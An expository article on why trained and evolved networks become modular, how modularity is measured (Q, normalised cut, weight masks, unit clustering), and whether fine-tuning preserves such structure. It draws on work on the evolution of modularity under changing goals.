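# Why training yields modular networks, and whether fine-tuning preserves that structure

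## What modules, checkpoints and fine-tuning are

A neural network is modular when it divides into modules, which are groups of units that work closely together and depend little on the rest of the network. Living things have modules at every scale, from parts of proteins to whole organs. Artificial networks have them too, though to what degree is still disputed. Modularity matters to people who study how AI models work internally because a modular network is much easier to understand, especially if its modules stay in place during further training.

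Suppose a researcher works out which few components of a language model do some job, such as keeping track of who did what to whom in a sentence. If the developer then trains the model further, nearly all of its internal numbers shift a little, and the finding may not hold for the new version. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that an explanation which holds at one stage of training may not apply at another. However, in the experiments of *Represented but misread* (2026), simple classifiers that read a text's authorship from a model's internal states worked almost as well when moved between an early and a final version, even though training had reorganised the states at the point where the model gives its answer.

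### Networks and their training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its smallest part, the unit or neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The output is the unit's activation. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as input. Weights change only in training, but activations vary with the network's input. A finding about a component's activations can therefore stop being true even if the component hasn't changed, because an earlier layer now gives it different inputs.

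A language model is a network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Most current ones are transformers. For every token, a transformer carries a long list of numbers from the first layer to the last, and this running list is the residual stream. Each layer adds to it twice. First come the attention heads, which bring in information from other positions in the text. Then an MLP, a block of ordinary units, works on each position separately. Barez and colleagues write this, leaving out some rescaling, as

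$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$. Since each step only adds something, the final state is a sum of contributions, and researchers can trace each one to a particular head or MLP. The same design lets every component read what all the earlier ones wrote. So the wiring diagram of a transformer doesn't reveal much about its modules; they have to come, if they come at all, from the values of the weights.

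Training starts from random weights. The network makes a prediction, a formula (the loss) measures how wrong it was, and an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Pretraining repeats this over an enormous body of text and produces a base model. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved copy is a checkpoint. Some research models, such as the Pythia family, come with a public series of checkpoints, so outsiders can follow a structure through training.

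Continued training keeps the same objective and feeds the model more text, often from one field such as medicine or programming. Fine-tuning is further training on narrower data or towards a new objective. The simplest form is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, and lowers the loss

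$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO began, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly DPO keeps the model close to that copy. DPO trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the frozen copy. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, another model or a check (such as whether a program passes its tests) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

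Any of these methods can either change all the weights or train a low-rank adapter. LoRA, the best-known kind of adapter, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction to it, so that the model uses $W + BA$, where $B$ is a tall thin matrix and $A$ a short wide one. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. LoRA doesn't necessarily leave most of a model's internal structure alone, because every input that passes through $W$ also passes through the correction, and training a small number of parameters can still change the model's behaviour a lot.

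### Structure and function

"Module" has two meanings in this literature. A network has structural modularity when it has many strong weights within groups of units and few between them. It has functional modularity when different groups serve different tasks. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) links these meanings to two families of methods, one based on weights and the other on activations.

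A firm with offices in two cities is structurally modular if people talk all day within each office but the two offices share only one short call a week. It is also functionally modular if one office does the accounts and the other does the selling. You can't tell this from the phone records, because each office might do half of both jobs. A firm could also be functionally modular without being structurally modular, if everyone works in one open-plan room and talks to everyone else, but different people do the accounts and the selling.

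Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built a network resembling the two-office firm. It had two groups of 100 units, with dense wiring inside each group and an adjustable fraction of the possible connections between them. Each group saw an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit or the other, depending on whether the two matched in parity (both odd or both even). Each group could recognise its own digit and needed only one bit from the other group, the parity of its digit.

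With about 18% of the possible cross-connections in place, the groups showed little to no specialisation, even though the network scores 0.35 on a standard index of structural modularity, where 0.5 is the ceiling for two equal groups. On two of the three measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1% of the possible connections were in place. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, found the same pattern with groups of 25 units. They also found that specialisation required digits that varied independently of one another, and that it arose most readily when units or connections were scarce. These toy networks, whose structure the experimenters imposed by hand, show that modular structure doesn't guarantee specialised function. They don't show how often networks that become modular by themselves also lack specialisation.

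The reverse case takes a little algebra. Let a network copy two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, to two outputs by way of two hidden units. The obvious design gives each number its own hidden unit and so has two perfect modules. Now mix the numbers instead:

$$h_1 = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{x_1 - x_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

The output layer can undo the mixture, since $(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2} = x_1$ and $(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt{2} = x_2$. Every unit now connects equally strongly to every unit in the next layer, so no structural module remains, and removing $h_1$ corrupts both outputs. But the two computations are still independent, and each module is now a direction at 45 degrees to the unit axes. Removing the hidden state's component along $(1,1)$ sets the first output to zero and leaves the second unchanged.

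Trained networks can be like this. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained networks on eleven small cognitive tasks and chose two unrelated ones: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They scored how cleanly removing one part harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. In one type of network, the score was 0.00 when the parts were sets of single units. It rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation first, as in the example above, and to 0.47 with a more general linear change of coordinates. A second type, with a different nonlinear function in its units, reached 0.59 on single units alone. Allowing a change of coordinates gives the search more freedom to find a separation, but they scored the separations on data held out from the search. They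 tested units and directions, not connections, so the result is about function without specialised neurons, which is close to function without structure but not the same.

### Circuits, features, dictionaries and probes

Ablation is the plainest way to find out what a part of a network does. The researcher sets its activation to zero, or to its average value, lets the rest of the network run, and sees what breaks. Activation patching replaces the activation with one from another run. Give a model a sentence about the Eiffel Tower and then the same sentence about the Colosseum, and copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the model now places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, that component carries information about the landmark. The size of the effect is

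$$s = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{\text{patched}})),$$

where $M$ measures how strongly the model $f$ favours the right answer. Both methods give causal evidence, with a catch: networks often have spare routes, and a component whose removal changes nothing may still have been doing work.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, and the connections between them, that carries out one task. The best-known example is a pair of attention heads that continue repeated sequences. After "A B C A", they make the model predict "B". Researchers find a circuit by ablating or patching components and connections one at a time and keeping those that affect the task. The result is usually incomplete. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. This incompleteness makes it harder to tell whether a circuit has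 survived further training.

Single units often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers mostly look for features instead. A feature is a direction in a network's activations that represents something recognisable in the input or output. For example, subtracting a model's average activations on prompts it answers from its average activations on prompts it refuses gives a feature for refusal. Shifting the activations along that direction makes refusals more or less likely. The model may also represent refusal in other ways. Training can rotate a feature's direction, so a direction found in one checkpoint may not represent the same feature in the next.

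A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features in bulk, without anyone naming them beforehand. It is a small separate network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually several times more of them than the activation vector has entries, and rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few. In its basic form it minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $z$ lists how strongly each dictionary entry is active and $D$ turns that list back into an activation vector. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. An SAE ordinarily learns from one location in one checkpoint, so nothing in its training prepares it for the activations of a later one.

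A probe is a simple classifier, usually a weighted sum and a threshold, trained to predict a property of the input from a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A probe can therefore stay accurate in a later checkpoint even if other parts of the model have stopped using that information or now use it differently.

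### A puzzle from evolution

Biologists were studying the origin of modules well before language models existed. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) describes modules in proteins, genes, cells, organs and ecosystems. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* notes that hearts, livers and eyes recur across the mammals with surprisingly little change. Researchers imitate evolution on a computer by mutating a population of circuits or networks, keeping the best performers and repeating this for thousands of generations. Yet this almost always produces tangled circuits or networks that do their task but can't be separated into parts. Mutation and selection operate in both cases, so something in real evolution must be missing from the simulations.

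*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) gives two reasons why simulated evolution tends to produce non-modular networks. Non-modular solutions far outnumber modular ones, and they usually score better. In one example, the non-modular circuit needs ten logic gates, one fewer than the modular circuit. Even when the simulation starts from a modular design, the modules disappear as links build up between them, because there are so many ways to link two modules that at least one nearly always improves the score.

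It is less clear what real evolution adds. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the proposals into those in which modularity brings an advantage of its own, such as robustness or quicker adaptation, and those in which it is a side effect, for instance of gene duplication. An explanation that holds for evolution need not hold for neural network training. But training is also a search for whatever scores best, so if non-modular solutions are more numerous and slightly better there too, a trained network that turns out modular also needs an explanation. Such an explanation is usually called a pressure, meaning anything in evolution or training that makes modular solutions score better or makes them easier to find.

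When Kashtan and colleagues took a system that had become modular under changing goals and then held the goal fixed, it lost its modularity. If pretraining supplies the pressure behind a module in a language model and fine-tuning removes it, the module might disappear too. But Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which poor data early in training left a network with permanent deficits, while equally poor data later did not. Those experiments concern damage, not modules, but they show that later training can fail to remove the effects of early training. A module in a base model could therefore depend on continued pressure and weaken once fine-tuning removes that pressure, or it could have been set into the weights early enough to persist.

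## How modularity is measured, and how modular trained networks are

Researchers usually measure structural modularity by treating the network as a graph, with units as points and connections as edges. To study functional modularity, they look for the weights or units that a task depends on, or for units that behave alike. These functional methods often give different results from the graph measures.

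### Q: connections inside groups, compared with chance

Counting the edges between groups isn't enough. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, points out that putting every unit into one big group leaves no edges between groups at all, and that such a division is worthless. A good division has fewer edges between groups than one would expect by chance. The measure Q expresses this as the share of edges inside groups minus the share expected from random wiring. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, write it as a sum over groups:

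$$Q = \sum_{s} \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left( \frac{d_s}{2L} \right)^2 \right].$$

$L$ is the number of edges in the whole network, and $l_s$ is the number inside group $s$. A unit's degree is the number of edges it has, and $d_s$ is the sum of the degrees in the group. The squared term is the chance level. Every edge has two ends, so the group holds $d_s$ of the $2L$ ends, and random pairing would put both ends of an edge in the group with probability $(d_s/2L)^2$. This baseline keeps each unit's degree and randomises only which units it connects to. It is the most common choice, according to *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019).

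Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The network has 7 edges, 3 of them inside each triangle. The corners of each triangle have degrees 2, 2 and 3, which makes 7 of the 14 edge ends. So

$$Q = 2\left(\frac{3}{7} - \frac{1}{4}\right) \approx 0.36.$$

Putting all six points in one group gives exactly 0, and separating one outer corner from the other five points gives −0.04. The maximum score for $g$ equal groups is $1 - 1/g$, so 0.36 is fairly high for two groups but would be modest for ten. Connections in a neural network differ in strength, so sums of absolute weights usually replace edge counts.

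### The normalised cut

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, use the normalised cut, or n-cut, instead. For groups $X_1, \dots, X_k$ it is

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)},$$

where $W(X_i, \bar X_i)$ is the total weight of the connections that leave group $i$, and the volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of its units' degrees, counted by weight. A low n-cut means a modular network. In the two triangles, one edge leaves each group of volume 7, so the n-cut is 2/7, or about 0.29.

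The number has a simple reading once it is divided by $k$. Pick a group at random, then pick one of its connection ends, with heavier connections more likely. The probability that this connection leads out of the group is n-cut$/k$, which is 1 in 7 for the triangles. If all the groups have the same volume, n-cut and Q contain the same information, because then

$$Q = 1 - \frac{1}{k} - \frac{\text{n-cut}}{k}.$$

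A researcher who uses n-cut has to choose the number of groups beforehand, while maximising Q also determines that number. Finding the best division under either measure is intractable in a large network. Filan and colleagues approximate it by spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the weights to give each unit $k$ coordinates. Strongly connected units tend to end up close together, and a standard algorithm then sorts the points into clusters.

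### Why a null model is needed

The formula for Q corrects for chance, but only for a division fixed in advance. In practice, researchers search a huge number of divisions for the best one, and some division nearly always looks good. Guimerà and colleagues consider a random graph with no modules, made of 200 points in which each pair has a 2% chance of an edge. An arbitrary division into seven groups puts about 8 edges inside each group, but a search typically finds a division with about 36 in each, which gives a Q of nearly 0.5.

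The remedy is to compare the network with a null model, which is a set of randomised copies. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes the standard procedure, which is to rewire the edges at random many times, find the best Q for each copy in the same way as for the real network, and see how far the real network's Q exceeds those of the copies. Researchers often state the difference in standard deviations (a z-score). But the best Q values of random copies don't follow a bell curve, so a z-score of 3 doesn't have its usual meaning. Counting how many copies have a lower Q than the real network avoids this problem.

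A neural network can have clusters simply because its weights are uneven in size. If a few weights are large and the rest are close to zero, some way of dividing the neurons into groups will put most of the total weight inside the groups. Filan and colleagues therefore compare a trained network with copies whose weights are shuffled within each layer. Any modularity beyond that of the copies must come from how the weights are arranged.

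### Trained networks against their shuffled copies

The first results of this kind came from *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which *Clusterability in Neural Networks* later replaced. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 units and classified small images. After ordinary training, the researchers pruned 90% of the weights while continuing to train. They divided each network into four clusters and compared it with 320 shuffled copies. They did this for ten networks per dataset, and for ten more trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training.

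| Dataset | Dropout | Mean n-cut, trained | Mean n-cut, shuffled | Networks that beat all 320 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | no | 2.00 | 2.04 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST | yes | 1.84 | 2.04 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | no | 1.88 | 1.99 | 10 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | yes | 1.73 | 2.01 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | no | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1 of 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.84 | 2.00 | 9 of 10 |

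Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks without dropout were actually less modular than every one of their copies. (They were also poor classifiers, with about 42% accuracy on new images.)

Beating all 320 copies is strong evidence that an effect exists, but the effect is small. An n-cut of 1.88 with four clusters means that, on average, 47% of a cluster's connection weight leads out of it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies. If the clusters had equal volumes, Q would be about 0.28, compared with 0.25 for the shuffled copies, out of a maximum of 0.75. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* calls the trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

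The same work tested whether training makes networks modular even when they learn nothing. Networks trained on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels learned nothing, and none was more modular than all its copies. With only 3,000 such images, networks without dropout could memorise the labels, and all ten were more modular than all their copies. So modularity seems to require learning, not just many weight updates. But the memorising networks reached a mean n-cut of 1.88, the same as the networks that had learned to recognise clothing, even though random labels have no subtasks for modules to perform. The memorising networks trained for longer, so the comparison isn't clean, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a cluster has a function.

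Filan and colleagues also tested six larger networks, dividing each into twelve clusters. The networks were pretrained to classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and were reliably more modular than 99 of 100 shuffled copies. One of them, Inception-V3, also had a low n-cut in absolute terms, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

There were many exceptions. Mid-sized networks trained on CIFAR-10 were typically no more modular than their copies unless training combined dropout with pruning. When the researchers divided the small networks into two clusters instead of four or more, none was significantly modular. Penalties on large weights had inconsistent effects. They sometimes produced an n-cut near zero because a few units had become disconnected from the rest, and the researchers then retrained those networks. All of these networks classify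 images, so the results may not apply to language models.

In one experiment, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of two digits side by side. For some networks, the label was the last figure of the digits' sum, so it would help to process each half of the image separately and combine the results at the end. For others, the two digits were always the same, and the label was that digit. The networks that had to add were more clustered relative to their shuffled copies, as one would expect if separable tasks lead to separate clusters, but their absolute n-cut was no lower.

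### Finding the weights that a task needs

Functional measures look for the parts of a network that a given task relies on. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) does this with masks that specify which weights to keep and which to set to zero. The researchers freeze a trained network's weights and give each one an adjustable probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. They then train only these probabilities on examples of one subtask, with a penalty for keeping weights. The final mask keeps or removes each weight but doesn't scale it, because scaling might change what the network computes.

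They mask weights rather than units because a unit can simply pass signals along. Two tasks may send signals through the same unit but use different weights for their computations, and a method that clusters units would miss that separation.

The most telling test inverts a mask, removing exactly the weights that the subtask needed. Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. They then removed the weights for the first pair. An ordinary feedforward network fell to 20% accuracy on the first pair but kept 94% on the second. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several time steps, the figures were 2% and 100%. The networks had learned addition twice, in two almost separate sets of weights. They are very modular by this measure, but they don't reuse one adder for both pairs, as an engineer's design would.

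In another experiment, networks had to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs. The two tasks shared more weights in the input and output layers and fewer in the layers between. Sharing seemed to depend more on where a task's data entered and left the network than on whether the tasks were alike. Image classifiers had specialised weights too. When the researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy dropped sharply on the missing class and hardly at all on the others. Without the weights for airplanes, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

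To state how much two tasks share, Csordás and colleagues use the Jaccard overlap (they call it intersection over union), the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index, $J$, also applies to sets of units, and researchers use it to compare tasks in language models. If one task relies on units 1 to 6 and another on units 5 to 8, they share two of the eight units that either uses, so $J = 2/8 = 0.25$.

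The Jaccard overlap is hard to interpret when the sets differ in size. Multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, so even if multiplication had used every addition weight, $J$ could not have exceeded 1/3.8, or 0.26. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller set. This gives 2/4 = 0.5 in the example with eight units, and 1 whenever one set contains the other. Some overlap also occurs by chance. The expected $J$ is about 0.33 for two tasks that each rely on a random half of a large network's units, and about 0.05 for two that each rely on a random tenth.

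### Grouping units by what they respond to or by what they affect

Some methods need no subtasks and instead group units that behave alike. Two units can be alike because they respond to the same inputs (upstream similarity) or because they have the same effect on the output (downstream similarity). For example, two units in a digit classifier that both respond to closed loops are similar upstream, but they differ downstream if one raises the score for 8 and the other lowers the score for 1.

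*Clustering units in neural networks* reports that the grouping of units depends on how their similarity is measured. The researchers trained 249 small networks on handwritten digits and scored the similarity of every pair of units within a layer in eight ways, four upstream and four downstream. For each method, they searched for the grouping with the highest Q. Upstream methods mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, as did downstream methods, but there was little agreement between the two types. Training made the upstream methods agree more with one another but only slightly narrowed the gap between upstream and downstream methods.

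Dropout raised Q more than anything else the researchers tried, while the number of clusters barely changed. They had expected it to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. They explain the result by saying that dropout turns units into near-copies of one another, so that a spare is available when one is switched off. Near-copies cluster well, but they don't amount to a division of labour. This may also be why dropout had such a large effect in the shuffling experiments, where it took CIFAR-10 networks from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10.

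### Whether graph measures reveal anything about function

One objection to Q and n-cut is that they measure only wiring, from which a researcher learns little about function. The clearest case is Béna and Goodman's two-group networks, which had almost no specialisation at a Q of 0.35. The evidence is stronger because they measured specialisation in three ways: they trained weight masks, checked how far each group's activity depended on its own digit, and retrained each group's output weights to name one digit or the other. Only the mask measure rose at all before the connections between the groups became extremely sparse, and it didn't rise much until Q passed about 0.4.

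The retraining test also shows how easily a functional measure can go wrong. At first, even groups with random, untrained weights performed excellently once their output weights were retrained, so the test could not measure what a group itself had learned. It became informative only after Béna and Goodman passed the output through a bottleneck of just five units.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) report that a training penalty that pulls weights into preset groups lowers accuracy and doesn't give the groups meaningful roles. They judge the groups' roles by how much one can tell about an image's class from which group responds to it most strongly.

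It is debatable whether specialisation should be measured by class. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) compared clusters from several image classifiers with random groups of units, using 19 groups of the same size and from the same layer for each cluster. When they switched the clusters off, unusually many proved highly important for accuracy, but the average cluster didn't always matter more than a random group, and in a network trained on CIFAR-10 it mattered less. They also optimised an image to excite each cluster as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite a whole group, its units probably respond to related things, and the clusters reliably did better on this test than the random groups. But switching off a cluster almost never hurt some classes much more than others. A cluster that detects fur, for example,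 would help the network recognise both cats and dogs, so it would fail a test based on class.

Clusters found from the weights alone did about as well in these tests as clusters found from activations. This favours graph measures, which can be computed without running the network. But the tests don't identify what a cluster does, and a cluster of near-identical units would probably pass them too, because one image excites all the units and switching them all off leaves none to do the same job. So graph clustering looks like a reasonable way to pick out groups of units for closer study.

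Functional and structural modularity can also appear at different times. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* found that, in recurrent networks trained to keep the activity of two groups of units independent, the groups specialised in function first and in structure later. A researcher who measured only the connections at an early checkpoint would have missed the functional specialisation.

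### What each measure could miss after fine-tuning

Q and n-cut, as researchers apply them to neural networks, ignore the sign of a weight. If fine-tuning reversed the sign of every connection between two groups, so that one suppressed what it used to excite, neither score would change. Filan and colleagues also leave out the biases, the constants that units add to their inputs, so n-cut would stay the same if fine-tuning changed only those. A network can also keep its score while its clusters exchange members, so a comparison of checkpoints has to include which units belong to each cluster. The scores can also change when the network's function doesn't, because mixing two hidden units, as in the network that copies two numbers, destroys the structural modules without changing any output.

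Weight masks have a different weakness. If a mask made for the base model fails on the fine-tuned one, the task may have moved to other weights, or the same weights may now receive different inputs. Training a new mask on the fine-tuned model shows which weights can do the task when the others are off, but these may not be the weights the model uses. If fine-tuning has taught a model to refuse a task, for example, a new mask might remove the refusal and recover the old skill. The module would look intact even though the model no longer does the task.

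Upstream clusters would stay the same if fine-tuning changed only how later layers use the units. Downstream clusters could stay the same even if the units came to respond to different inputs. The Jaccard overlap between two tasks can also stay the same, at a quarter for example, even if both tasks have moved to entirely new units. To detect the move, a researcher would have to compute the overlap between the units a task uses before fine-tuning and those it uses afterwards.

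## Goals that change but share parts

Kashtan and Alon (2005), in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs*, proposed an explanation for why simulated evolution produces tangled networks while living things have modules. Most simulations reward the same goal throughout. In nature the goal keeps changing, but each new goal contains many of the old subproblems. For example, animals that spread into a colder region still have to find food, avoid predators and reproduce, but in somewhat different ways. Kashtan and Alon call such a sequence modularly varying goals, and claim that it makes modules evolve even though nothing rewards modularity directly.

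### The circuits and the artificial retina

Their first system was a circuit of NAND gates. A NAND gate has two inputs and outputs 0 only if both are 1. A string of bits, the circuit's genome, specified the wiring. The simulation scored each circuit by the fraction of all possible inputs for which it gave the right output.

Under the fixed goal, a circuit had to compute (x XOR y) AND (w XOR z), where XOR outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Under changing goals, the simulation alternated between AND and OR every 20 generations but kept the two XORs the same. In Kashtan and colleagues' example, the tangled ten-gate circuit evolved under the fixed goal, and the modular eleven-gate circuit evolved under the changing goals. Two of the modular circuit's three modules computed the XORs, and the third computed AND or OR, depending on the current goal.

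The second system was a small neural network that received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right. *Guiding Neuroevolution with Structural Objectives* (Ellefsen, Huizinga and Torresen, 2019) describes the standard version of the task. Each side can show 16 patterns, 8 of which count as targets. Under one goal, the network must output yes if both sides show a target, which happens in 64 of the 256 possible images. Under the other, it must output yes if at least one side does, which happens in 192. Kashtan and Alon evolved these networks too, without gradient descent. They reported that a fixed goal produced non-modular networks, while changing goals produced networks with one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two results.

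Surprisingly, changing goals also made evolution faster. Kashtan and colleagues measure the speedup by comparing how many generations a random population needs to reach a perfect solution with and without switching goals. In the logic circuits, the speedup grew roughly as the 0.7 power of the time needed under a fixed goal, so a goal that took ten times as long to reach when fixed got about five times the speedup.

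Once modules had evolved, populations adapted to a change of goal quickly and with few mutations. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) evolved circuits for 100,000 generations under goals that changed by replacing one XOR at a time with its opposite, EQ, which outputs 1 if its inputs are equal. After a few thousand generations, populations often adapted to a switch within a single generation, usually by one or two mutations. Populations that had evolved under a fixed goal needed about a dozen times as many generations and five times as many mutations.

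### One switch worked through

A modular circuit shows why so few mutations can be enough. Call the outputs of the two XOR modules $a$ and $b$. Each module takes four NAND gates, and three more gates can combine them:

$$\text{NAND}\big(\text{NAND}(a,b),\ \text{NAND}(a,b)\big) = a \text{ AND } b,$$

$$\text{NAND}\big(\text{NAND}(a,a),\ \text{NAND}(b,b)\big) = a \text{ OR } b.$$

That makes eleven gates, and the two versions differ in only two wires. Suppose the circuit computes AND when the goal switches to OR. The two functions agree whenever $a$ and $b$ are equal, so the circuit is still right for 8 of the 16 inputs. If a mutation moves the first wire, the first inner gate becomes NAND$(a,a)$ and the whole circuit outputs $a$, which is right for 12 inputs. If a second mutation moves the other wire, the circuit is right for all 16. Each mutation improves the score by itself, so selection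 can keep the first before the second occurs.

In a non-modular circuit, the same gate may contribute to both an XOR and the final combination. A change that corrects some outputs is then likely to break others, and the circuit may need several changes that help only when they occur together. After each switch of goals, lineages that can reach the new goal in a few mutations outcompete the others. Over thousands of switches, the population settles on circuits that are a few mutations from a good solution to the other goal.

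This readiness requires an eleventh gate. While the goal is AND, the two inner gates do exactly the same thing, so a circuit that never had to compute OR would need only one of them.

### A version with exact solutions

Kashtan and colleagues wanted a model simple enough to solve with algebra. Their "organism" is a matrix $A$ that turns an input vector $v$ into an output $Av$, and its fitness is

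$$F(A) = F_0 - \|Av-u\|^2 - \varepsilon\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}^2,$$

where $u$ is the desired output, $F_0$ is the highest possible benefit and $\varepsilon$ is a small cost on large entries. The entries move in the direction that raises fitness fastest. This makes it a model of gradient descent as much as of evolution, and the last term is what machine-learning researchers call weight decay.

In an example with two inputs and two outputs, the first goal is to turn $(1,1)$ into $(1,1)$, and the second is to turn $(1,-1)$ into $(1,-1)$. The modular solution satisfies both goals by passing each input straight to its own output, so the first row of the matrix is $a_{11}=1$, $a_{12}=0$.

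The first goal alone requires only that $a_{11}+a_{12}=1$. Write $p$ for that sum and $m$ for the difference $a_{11}-a_{12}$. With time scaled to remove the overall rate, the first row changes as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -4(p-1) - 2\varepsilon p, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = -2\varepsilon m.$$

The sum of the two entries quickly reaches roughly 1, while their difference, which would have to be 1 in the modular solution, slowly shrinks to zero. Both entries therefore end up near ½, and each output depends equally on both inputs. The penalty on this matrix is $\varepsilon$, half the modular matrix's $2\varepsilon$, because two connections of ½ have a smaller sum of squares than one connection of 1.

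Under the second goal, $p$ and $m$ swap roles. The difference moves quickly to 1 and the sum starts to drift. If the goals alternate before either quantity drifts far, both stay near 1, which is true only of the modular matrix. The model also reproduces the speedup. Under a fixed goal, settling takes time of order $1/\varepsilon$, because the last stretch is slow movement along a nearly flat ridge. When the goals alternate, that ridge becomes a steep slope half of the time.

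In the model, switching to the second goal also supplies information about which input should determine which output. The first goal can't supply this because the two inputs are always equal under it. Béna and Goodman's networks, which specialised only when their two digits varied independently, seem to be another example.

### Goals without shared parts, and goals that stop changing

The shared parts matter because random changes in the goal usually don't produce modules. Kashtan and colleagues explain this geometrically. The solutions to each goal form a line or plane in the space of possible matrices. For two random goals, these lines or planes almost never meet, so the system wanders around the place where they come closest and does badly at both goals. When the goals share parts, they meet or nearly meet.

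Populations can also come to adapt quickly to changing goals without becoming modular. Parter and colleagues found this in populations switching between goals that share no parts but happen to have solutions only a few mutations apart. So selection under changing goals favours networks that are close to a solution for the next goal. Shared subproblems are probably the most common way to get that closeness, but non-modular networks can have it too.

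Goals that share parts don't guarantee modular networks either. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* describes simulated gene networks whose target patterns alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other. Modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, even in a variant where only half of the genes were involved in the host-parasite interaction.

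Once the goal stopped changing, the modules in Kashtan and Alon's simulations degraded rapidly. In the solvable model, $m$ decays at the rate $2\varepsilon$, so with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it halves in about 35 units of time. The system corrects an error in its output about 200 times faster than that, so its performance would look settled long before its structure was.

In this model, modularity decays under a fixed goal only if something else drives the decay. When $\varepsilon = 0$, the equation for $m$ gives no change, so a modular matrix stays modular. Parter and colleagues report something similar for circuits. When they fixed the goal, the circuits became less ready for new goals within a few tens of generations, provided that selection also favoured small circuits. They say even slight pressure is enough, but the penalty in the run they show was 0.2 for each gate beyond ten. A perfect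 circuit scores 1, so one extra gate was as bad as getting a fifth of the outputs wrong. A gentler penalty might make the decay much slower. For a fine-tuned model, one would therefore need to know whether the new training rewards non-modular connections, as well as whether the old pressure has gone.

### Goals the population has never met

The biologists Kirschner and Gerhart proposed that organisms are built so that random mutations often produce something useful, an idea known as facilitated variation. Parter and colleagues tested whether changing goals could produce this property in circuits and in folded RNA molecules. They mixed equal numbers of genomes evolved under fixed goals and under changing goals, set a new goal, and recorded which group's descendants took over. When the new goal combined familiar subgoals in a new way, the descendants of the changing-goal genomes won about 75%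 of the circuit runs and 68% of the RNA runs. When one subgoal was entirely new, they still won about 70% of the circuit runs, but the changing-goal RNA populations adapted no faster than the fixed-goal ones. On random goals, neither group had an advantage.

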